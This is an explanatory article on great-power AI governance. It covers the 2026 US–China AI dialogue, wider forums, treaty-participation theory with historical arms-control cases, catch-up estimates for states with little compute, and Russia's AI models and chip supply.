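# Russia, North Korea and other states without leading AI firms in great-power AI governance

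## The AI talks between the great powers and who takes part

The United States and China have the world's strongest AI industries, and since 2024 their governments have talked on and off about the dangers of AI. Russia and North Korea both have nuclear weapons, but neither has a leading AI company or takes part in those talks. Great-power AI governance is the effort of the strongest states to agree on rules for AI. As in arms control, an agreement between two states binds only those two, and it may be worth little if a third can do what it forbids.

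States that join an agreement are parties to it, and all others are non-parties. Many non-parties stay out because the matter hardly concerns them. Outlier states are harder to deal with because they stay outside an agreement or openly defy it despite ordinary diplomatic pressure. Parties also need verification, which is a way to check that the others comply. How difficult this is depends on the technology being checked.

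### Frontier AI, compute and chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier last year may be ordinary now. Because the same model can write software, help a biologist and find flaws in a bank's computer systems, a government cannot restrict a dangerous version and leave a harmless one alone. The size of the gap between the two leaders, the United States and China, is disputed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put China "substantially behind" in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) responded with figures from Stanford's AI Index: in March 2026 the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. User preferences are an imperfect measure of the capabilities that concern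 defence ministries.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. For training, engineers measure it as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), which they calculate by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each chip performs per second and the length of the run in seconds. A chip of the class of Nvidia's H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. Ten thousand of them, working at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Very few countries have compute on this scale. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 percent, which leaves about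 10 percent for the rest of the world.

Governments can partly measure AI capability by counting advanced chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories and can be licensed individually. They can't track ideas or software this way. In May 2026, according to a Reuters report that Fudan University relays, the US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. Rules from January of that year required the chips to pass through the United States for testing before reaching the buyers.

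The count is incomplete, though. Chinese-made AI chips accounted for more than 41 percent of shipments within China in 2025, and no American licence covers those. A company can also rent chips in another country, or train a model on the answers of a stronger one. This second method, called distillation, gives it some of the stronger model's ability without the hardware that produced it. Thieves can also copy a finished model, since it is a set of files. So although chips are a fair guide to who can build a frontier model, they are of little use for judging who can obtain one.

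### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had prepared for the talks at their San Francisco summit in 2023. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Geneva as a preliminary meeting that produced no joint statement, common project or rules. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American export controls on chips.

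Accounts of who took part in that meeting differ. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* considers the American side generalist too, because it was led by the White House and the State Department and not by an agency that tests frontier models. It gives this as the main reason the talks ended when Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. A simpler explanation is that the new administration had little interest in them. Geopolitechs calls it lukewarm and more occupied with chip controls. After Biden and Xi made a statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, the formal talks on AI stopped for well over a year.

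The AI talks resumed when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House issued no matching statement, so the American account has to come from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them up while competing. He said other nations were in the race, "but mostly it is the two of us." Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal groups. Both governments can easily agree on that aim, but the protocol would not obviously cover North Korea, which is a state.

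The officials running the talks had also changed. Diplomats had run the Chinese side in Geneva, but by 2026, Fudan University noted, the trade negotiators of both countries were doing most of the coordination. These negotiators had the advantage of meeting often. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming round as the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return, with Bessent in the lead. It took place that month within the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This probably makes it harder for other countries to join, because the trade talks also cover tariffs and chip licences, in which a third country has no role.

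China and the United States put the arrangement into writing during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. AI is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The item covers a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published nearly the same text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. They differ mainly in what they call the technology, because Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence".

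Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify a call, or what each side would have to tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts saw value in working groups that could stop a problem from growing. By 17 November, seven weeks later, the governments had still not named the channel's staff, a threshold for using it, or a separate date for the next exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over weighty decisions, but China's public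 summary listed neither. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and cited in the same article, warned that without shared criteria, one side may mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump publicly warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The next day Bessent announced on CNBC that the two had reached an understanding about war.

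AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent giving two different rules. He says first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and a few sentences later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would cover a single drone choosing a single target, but the second would cover it only if that counted as a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it might mean an officer who decides or one who watches a screen and could in principle object. A written text would have to settle these points, and neither government has released one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. For now the agreement is one minister's account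 of a conversation, so a third state that wanted to accept the same rule would have no text to sign.

### The wider forums

Other bodies admit more states but ask less of them. The broadest is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states, which formally includes Russia and North Korea. The United States sent a White House adviser. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A scientific panel of 40 members supplies it with evidence, but the panel's chairs decline to recommend policies for fear of politicising the science. The Dialogue's purpose is also unsettled. In the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first.

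The UN has an older forum for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed these weapons in Geneva for years. Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of conferences on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, in 2023. That same year, Britain hosted the first of a series of summits on AI in general at Bletchley Park. Both series produce non-binding declarations.

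The United States and China are also each gathering partner countries. In July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Asia Times counts 28 partners for China there, mainly from the Global South. The American counterpart, Pax Silica, deals more with the supply of chips and minerals than with safety. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, including the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

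| Forum | United States | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Member | Member | Outside | Outside |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2026 | Seat as UN member; sent an adviser | Seat as UN member | Seat as UN member | Seat as UN member |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Party | Party | Party | Non-party |
| Bletchley Park summit declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
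| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No invitation | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| G7 summit, Évian, 2026 | Member | Outside | Outside | Outside |
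| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Outside | Founder | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The last row does not show whether Russia and North Korea signed, because Tanner and colleagues give the number of signatories but not their names. Of the forums listed, only the UN Global Dialogue certainly has a seat for all four states, and it cannot bind any of them. Invited states may also refuse to sign. The United States and China have both turned down texts they could have signed, and by 2026 neither would endorse the REAIM declaration.

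### Two powers, or more

The boldest case for a two-power lead comes from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks. Its essay of 13 May 2026, which *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises, warns that general-purpose AI is advancing fast and that a loss of control over it could set off nuclear, biological, financial and other crises at once. The essay argues that somebody has to bring the world to a workable framework, and that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to do it. The compute figures lend this some support, but even if only these two countries can lead, it does not follow that they would be enough on their own. "Convening power" itself implies that other countries would take part.

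Bessent has a similar idea, but with the United States as the only leader. It would put its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world", as quoted by Fudan University. The Chinese government formally wants the United Nations at the centre and rules that rest on broad consensus, which is hard to reconcile with a framework that two governments design.

Chinese scholars also disagree about who should take part. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against a closed club of a few technological powers and wants the Global South included. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would start with the existing Chinese and US statements on human control of nuclear weapons and extend them to the other nuclear powers, naming Britain, France and Russia.

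Two days after Xi left Washington, the Russian historian Andrei Sidorov expressed regret to the television host Vladimir Solovyov that the dialogue had only two members and that they were, for now, inviting nobody else. The state broadcaster's news site reported his remarks under a headline about the importance of Russian participation, *Историк отметил важность участия России в диалоге США и Китая* (Kazakov, 2026). Sidorov was one commentator on state media, and his remarks are not a statement of Russian policy. His complaint is still unusual because he also accepted the reason for the arrangement, saying that Trump deals with Xi because China and the United States lead in AI. He proposed that Russia's political parties put AI at the top of their agenda. On his view, Russia must catch up in AI to join the talks, whereas under Sun's proposal it would already qualify because of its nuclear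 weapons.

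## How to tell whether an agreement needs a given state

Sidorov and Sun Chenghao can both be right about what would qualify Russia for the talks, because they have different agreements in mind. A state that barely matters to a limit on frontier training may be essential to a rule on nuclear command (the people, sensors, communications and procedures a government uses to control and launch its nuclear weapons). For decades, economists have studied which states an agreement needs, mostly for treaties on pollution. Much of their work applies to AI, although a training run is easier to hide than a country's emissions.

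### Barrett's theory of participation

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts international problems by how many countries have to help solve them (summarized in Anomaly 2009, *Book Review*). Some tasks, such as diverting an asteroid, need only one capable country. Slowing climate change takes the combined effort of the large emitters, but it hardly matters whether a small country like Monaco takes part. Eradicating polio takes every country. *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis* applies the same reasoning to three tropical diseases, each of which can be eradicated only if every country eliminates it at home.

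Polio is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least cooperative state capable of causing harm. In an agreement on frontier AI training, even a hostile state becomes a weak link only once it gets enough chips or a copy of someone else's model.

States join treaties voluntarily, and no world authority can force them to comply. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concludes that a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by staying in than by leaving, given how the others will react. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that members of environmental treaties usually do more for the common goal when a country joins and less when one leaves. Doing less punishes the country that left, but it also hurts the remaining members, so that country may doubt they will do it. Barrett (1998)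 therefore requires a treaty to be rational for the group as well as for each member, since diplomats who meet face to face can look for a bargain that suits them all better.

If the parties can renegotiate in this way, two states can still sustain full cooperation, but three or more may be unable to. Barrett calls the difference between two players and three "huge". This is probably the best theoretical argument for a deal between only the United States and China, but it holds only if no third state can build what the deal forbids. A state that can is a third player even if it takes no part in the talks. Barrett also finds that cooperation is often hardest to sustain where it would be most valuable. Deterring a state that would gain a lot by defecting takes severe punishment, which tends to hurt the states that impose it.

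Barrett treats staying out of a treaty as a harder problem than cheating on it. The worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a penalty large enough to keep states in the treaty is also large enough to deter cheating. This argument is less convincing for weapons than for pollution. A state that secretly violates an arms treaty gains surprise, which a state that openly stays out does not have, and the other members can't punish a violation they haven't detected.

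The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the model of a successful agreement. It bans trade between parties and non-parties in the chemicals that destroy ozone. The parties had a selfish reason to enforce the ban, because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. When Russia, already a party, later threatened not to comply, the others hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and Barrett reports that this worked. Anomaly thinks Barrett gives the treaty's design too much credit, since the banned chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. The objection also applies to AI, because a state that gives up frontier training has no cheap substitute except access to somebody else's models.

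Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that an effective climate treaty must attract broad participation, get participants to comply, and require a large change in behaviour, all at the same time. Negotiators can easily meet one or two of these conditions by sacrificing the rest. Nearly every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and complied with it perfectly, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions. The UN Global Dialogue on AI similarly has broad participation but requires little, if any, change in behaviour.

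### Minimum participation rules

Negotiators often try to solve the participation problem with a minimum participation rule, under which a treaty takes effect only once named states, or a set number of states, have joined. No country then has to restrain itself while its rivals carry on. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) examines why countries with a reason to free-ride would accept such a rule. It models treaty formation as a three-stage game in which the countries set the minimum themselves, and finds that some of them form a coalition with a binding minimum.

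The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, has pointed out that the rule deters free-riders only if the other states would do nothing if too few states joined, and that this threat is not credible in the vast majority of cases.

The rule for entry into force can also make a state necessary that otherwise would not be. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 percent, refused to ratify. Without Russia's share of about 17 percent, the remaining countries could reach only 47 percent, so Russia could decide by itself whether the treaty took effect. It ratified in 2004. Russia had little to lose, since its emissions in 2005 were almost 29 percent below its limit, and Barrett attributes its participation to this surplus of emission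 rights. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, including North Korea, and has never entered into force.

### Three questions about a state

Barrett's theory leads to a test with three parts. The most obvious is whether the state can build what the agreement forbids. If it can, the parties' restraint may only move the danger elsewhere, as the ozone negotiators feared production would move. The important measure is breakout time, the time a state needs to reach a forbidden capability once it decides to try. A state ten years away can stay outside a five-year agreement with little risk to the parties. If it is six months away, the parties must be able to detect the attempt and respond within six months.

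A state may also be able to wreck the agreement without building anything. In a self-enforcing treaty, each party stays only while staying is better than leaving, so an outsider can break the treaty by making it better for one party to leave. A spoiler is a state that can make an agreement fail even though it could not win the competition the agreement regulates. It might steal a frontier model and publish it, or sabotage a data centre and let suspicion fall on a party. In a forum that works by consensus, it can vote no. An outsider may also give parties a legal ground to withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites the rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that a state may withdraw after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, and gives the example of a non-party that gains a realistic chance of overtaking the parties in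 AI.

The last part of the test is whether the state controls something the others need. The Netherlands has no AI model that rivals the American or Chinese ones, but it is home to ASML, and an agreement that limits chips would be much weaker without control of ASML's chipmaking machines. Russia had similar leverage over the Kyoto Protocol because of its share of emissions.

A state that passes any part of the test matters to the agreement, but it does not always have to sign. The parties may be able to tolerate a builder if they can monitor it and slow it down, and they can guard against some kinds of spoiler with better security. A supplier can help by licensing its exports without joining. Requiring all these states to join can make the agreement harder to reach. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that arms control is more feasible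 when fewer countries are necessary for it to succeed.

The test also leaves out legitimacy, which is Cai Cuihong's main concern. Exclusion can cause resentment. Barrett gives the example of Britain bringing climate change to the UN Security Council, which angered many countries without a seat because it had not gone to the General Assembly. Such resentment could lead a harmless non-party to obstruct an agreement, so legitimacy has some bearing on who can wreck one.

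### Four subjects, four lists of states

The same state can pass the test for one agreement and fail it for another.

| Subject of the agreement | Who can do the forbidden thing | How an outsider could wreck it | What outsiders may control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | The nine nuclear-armed states | By speeding up its own launch decisions until its rivals do the same | Knowledge of its own command systems |
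| Autonomous weapons | Many states, including some with modest industries | By using them in a war, or selling them | Components and export licences |
| Frontier training | A few states if the limit is high, many if it is low | By training above the limit, or by stealing and publishing a model | Chip factories and chip-making machines |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Anyone with a copy of a capable model | By sheltering the culprits, or committing the crimes itself | Police cooperation and the release of models |

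An agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches should include all nine nuclear-armed states. Russia belongs in it because of its arsenal, even though it is weak in AI. A deal without all nine would still be worth having, because each government that keeps humans in charge removes one source of accidental war. Governments will be under pressure to defect, since one that expects its rival to decide in minutes will want software that decides as fast. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon already plans to connect nuclear command with a wider system that uses AI to sort and analyse incoming information.

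Verifying compliance is the hard part of an AI agreement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI.

Autonomous weapons are close to the opposite case. CNAS argues that the more widely a weapon has spread, the more countries must agree to limits on it for those limits to last. Even support from a large majority is no use if the states that make or use the weapon don't join. CNAS also thinks that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies during a war more than world opinion does. If so, the states that matter most to an army are its likely opponents, and two rivals could usefully agree on limits even if other states stayed out.

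Which states an agreement on misuse needs depends on whether it aims to control access to AI models or to catch the people who misuse them. Only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make the strongest models, so the two governments could do a lot by controlling who gets access. Catching the people who misuse them depends on every government, because a gang needs only one that will leave it alone. Bessent's protocol deals with access, so it would do little about a country that shelters hackers.

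Which states an agreement on frontier training needs depends on how quickly a state with little compute can catch up and where the parties set the limit.

### How long a laggard takes to catch up

Engineers combine compute and algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute. A developer who finds a method that needs half as many operations for the same result has doubled its effective compute without buying a chip. Suppose the leaders freeze the frontier, and a laggard has a fraction f of their effective compute. If its effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it has f × g^t, and it has caught up when this equals 1. Solving for t gives

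t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

A laggard with one hundredth of the leaders' effective compute needs 4.2 years if g is 3, and 2.6 years if g is 6.

The starting gap matters less than one might expect because only its logarithm enters the calculation. If the leaders cut the laggard's chips by a further factor of ten, they gain 2.1 years at g = 3, or 1.3 years at g = 6. Cutting them by another factor of ten gains the same amount of time and is probably harder.

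If the laggard's stock of chips stays the same, g is the yearly gain from better algorithms, and estimates of it vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports the older standard figure, from 2024, as 2.83. That figure covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also includes the later stages of training and arrives at about 3.5.

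*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a common scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability increases with compute, since models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size. It attributes improvement at the frontier that compute could not explain to better algorithms. Its central estimate of this algorithmic improvement is a factor of 6 a year, but estimates from the three families range from 1 to 50.

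The highest figures come from a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. It estimates how fast the compute needed to match a given level of ability falls once somebody has reached that level, which is closer to the question here. Depending on how the data are averaged, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year. The post's own estimate is 20, with a range of 2 to 200. A critic replied that later models may do well partly because developers tune them to the tests and because test questions leak into the training data, but agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low for catching up.

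| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Years to catch up from 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 6.6 to 2.6 |
| 2024 figure, pre-training only | 2.83 | 4.4 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.6 (never to 1.2) |
| *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 1.1 |

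Catching up is probably faster than leading, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how others reached it, and can train on a stronger model's answers. Most of these advantages depend on the leaders continuing to publish their methods and sell access to their models. Under a strict agreement they might do neither, and the high estimates would then no longer apply.

The formula also leaves out theft, which lets a laggard catch up at once by copying a finished model. It leaves out several ways a shortage of chips can hold a state back, too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the measured progress came from growth in compute, because some methods pay off mainly in very large runs. A laggard with few chips would then gain less than the leaders did. Finding new methods also takes experiments, and *My picture of the present in AI* counts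 compute for these among the inputs to algorithmic progress. Running a finished model takes compute as well, so a state might match the leaders' best model and still be able to run only a few copies.

The largest omission is what the leaders freeze. If they limit only the size of training runs, their models will keep improving, as Finke points out, because data and algorithms keep getting better. A laggard that adopts these improvements at the same rate stays at the same fraction f and can close the gap only by adding chips. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that pace, a laggard would go from a hundredth of the limit to the limit in 2.9 years. If it could only double its compute each year, it would need 6.6 years.

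On most of these assumptions, the answer is between one and seven years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a US–China deal without global enforcement would be undone by the next closest actor, "likely in a couple of years". Catching up would only bring the laggard to a level the parties have already reached, but they would then have to decide whether to let it go further alone. Finke considers a non-party acquiring enough chips for a training run at the limit, and would let parties leave on four months' notice because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build.

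### What a lower limit does to the list

Which states an agreement needs also depends on how high it sets the limit. Nvidia's H100, the predecessor to the H200, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A thousand H100s would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP and nearly eight years to complete one of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand would complete the larger run in about 290 days.

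Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about half a million dollars for 16 H100 chips, so a thousand would cost around $31 million. Almost any government could pay that, and so could many companies and universities. Completing the larger run in three months would take about 32,000 chips, which would cost roughly a billion dollars, not counting buildings and electricity. Far fewer states could afford this, and export controls would make a purchase of that size hard to hide.

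A low limit holds back the parties' own models more, but it also makes many more states able to break the agreement. In the formula, a state that can manage a hundredth of a 10^26 run starts at f = 1/100 if the limit is 10^26, but at f = 1, with no catching up to do, if the limit is 10^24.

As algorithms improve, an agreement that limits training compute will need more states to take part, because parties that want to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now will match one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the same run will match one of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today.

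### Two treaties that began without important powers

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington naval treaty in February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of their battleships, with a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. A primary motive, according to CNAS, was to avoid a costly arms race at sea. Germany was absent, and the Treaty of Versailles already restricted it to armoured ships of 10,000 tons. Soviet Russia, whose fleet was in ruins after revolution and civil war, was not invited. It protested and declared it would not recognise decisions made without it.

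The Washington naval treaty of 1922 left out Germany and Soviet Russia. Neither could then have built a modern battle fleet, so their absence did almost no harm at first. But in 1929 Germany laid down the *Deutschland*, a ship of officially 10,000 tons with 11-inch guns, heavier than any cruiser's. France responded with a fast battleship, the *Dunkerque*, and Italy responded to France with two larger ones. Britain then made separate naval agreements with Germany in 1935 and the Soviet Union in 1937. The absent states had strained the treaty, but it lapsed before the Soviet agreement because Japan, a dissatisfied original member, had given notice in December 1934. The German case also shows that a state's breakout time can shrink during the life of a treaty, so the parties have to repeat the test.

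CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes a less formal attempt that preceded the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In March 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests, on condition that the United States and Britain also stopped. The moratorium began seven months later, after a rush of final tests, and lasted almost three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. France had exploded its first bomb in February 1960, when the other three had paused their tests. Soviet officials cited the French tests among their justifications, so a state outside the moratorium had given Moscow at least a pretext for ending it.

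The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect once the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all ratified it, a minimum participation rule covering only the indispensable states. France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first bomb in October 1964, did so until 1980. Together they exploded more than sixty nuclear devices in the atmosphere after the treaty took effect, compared with over 400 by the three parties before it. The treaty also failed to stop China from becoming a nuclear power. In July 1963 the Americans had sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against the Chinese programme, without success.

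The three parties kept to the treaty anyway. They were far ahead of France and China and could go on testing underground, so neither country gave them a strong reason to leave. Fallout also accumulates, so every atmospheric test they gave up reduced the harm, whatever France and China did. A limit on frontier training would work the same way if the danger grows with the number of powerful AI systems. If the danger is that a single system escapes human control, one determined non-party could defeat the agreement's purpose.

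## What Russia can build: models, chips and military AI

Russia's two leading AI companies are Sberbank (Sber), a state-owned bank that makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine and makes a rival family of models. Sberbank presented its newest model, GigaChat 4, in November 2026. According to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), the model can plan a long task, use software tools, check its results and work in the background for several hours. Leading foreign models could already do this.

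ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release, gives Sberbank's own scores for GigaChat 4. The model scored 86 in Russian-language conversation, compared with 82 for Qwen 3.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. On general tasks it tied for first place at 87 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also Chinese. The comparison covers four Chinese models and a French one, but no American ones. At most, the scores show that Sberbank's model is about level with some good Chinese models on tests that Sberbank chose.

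Independent rankings put Russia lower, though they are about a year older. The best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of Arena, behind even old versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to a late 2025 Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. That is a poor result, since Russian is the one language where Russian companies should have an advantage. A Stanford index of national AI strength ranked Russia 28th out of 36 countries.

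Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, estimated in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, and Chinese models about as far behind American ones. He blamed a shortage of compute, saying that Chinese developers can run many more experiments in parallel, according to Computerra (2026). He also said he feared the lag would persist, according to Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station. Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed about the difficulties, Business FM (2026) reports. In June, though, Gref had placed Russia among the top five countries in AI and said that the gap was shrinking. He has an incentive to understate the gap, which helps to sell GigaChat, but also to overstate it, which helps to make the case for public money.

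If Gref's September figures are right, Russia is about a year behind the United States. That is surprisingly close for a country with so few chips, and is probably due in large part to Chinese models.

### Building on Chinese models

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download them, run them and train them further. T-Bank, a large private Russian bank, built its first public language models on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and a later one on Qwen 3. The bank says this saves up to 90 percent of the cost of training from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The same paper says that prominent models from Yandex and Sberbank are reportedly based on Chinese ones too.

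A model "based on" another may copy its published design or start from its published weights. Copying the design saves research but little compute, because the developer still does all the training. Starting from the weights, as T-Bank did, also avoids most of the compute. Sberbank describes GigaChat 4's architecture as its own. If so, the model is not simply a retrained Chinese one, though Sberbank could still have borrowed Chinese methods or trained it on Chinese models' answers.

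The six-month lag Gref cites therefore reflects how quickly Russian companies follow when Chinese companies publish their work. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the lag would probably grow, and Russia's own compute would determine how much.

### How much compute Russia has

Russia shares with every other country the tenth or so of the world's AI computing power that the United States and China do not have. The research group Epoch AI calls even Germany, Japan and France marginal. Its database of GPU clusters covered only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, so small national shares in it would be unreliable anyway. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the main type of chip for AI.)

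The highest-ranked Russian system on the June 2025 TOP500 list of supercomputers was Yandex's Chervonenkis, in 79th place with a peak of 29.4 petaflops, or 2.94 × 10^16 operations a second (The Moscow Times, 2025). The list measures high-precision arithmetic, but AI training uses lower precision, at which the machine's Nvidia A100 chips are about 16 times faster. Its peak speed for AI training is therefore roughly 4.7 × 10^17 operations a second, equal to that of about 470 H200 chips. Moscow State University's MSU-270, which the university advertises as having 400 petaflops for AI, is about the same size, according to figures in www1.ru (2025).

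In May 2026, by comparison, the US government cleared Chinese companies to buy up to about 750,000 H200s. Epoch AI lists a planned 2026 expansion of xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 550,000 newer chips, with the computing power of about 1.4 million H100s.

At 40 percent of its peak speed, Chervonenkis would take two months to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP and almost 17 years to complete one of 10^26. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was close to the frontier at the end of 2024, with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A Russian company could repeat that run on Chervonenkis in about seven months, if it had the skill and was willing to use the machine for nothing else. The Russia Program therefore seems to go too far when it concludes that Russian companies can adjust existing models on small clusters but can't train large ones from scratch.

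The TOP500 list is also a poor guide to Russia's supercomputers, because owners submit their machines voluntarily and a company that bought its chips through smugglers has a strong reason not to.

### How sanctions work and how chips get through

Before 2022, Russian companies could buy as many chips as they could pay for. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025) reports that vendors would deliver and install even 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that Sberbank's Christofari supercomputer had a link to Microsoft's cloud for extra capacity. Russia therefore had little reason to develop its own GPUs.

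After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States banned the sale of advanced chips to Russia. The ban also covers certain products made abroad with American equipment, software or designs, and almost every advanced chip factory uses some of these. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan added bans of their own.

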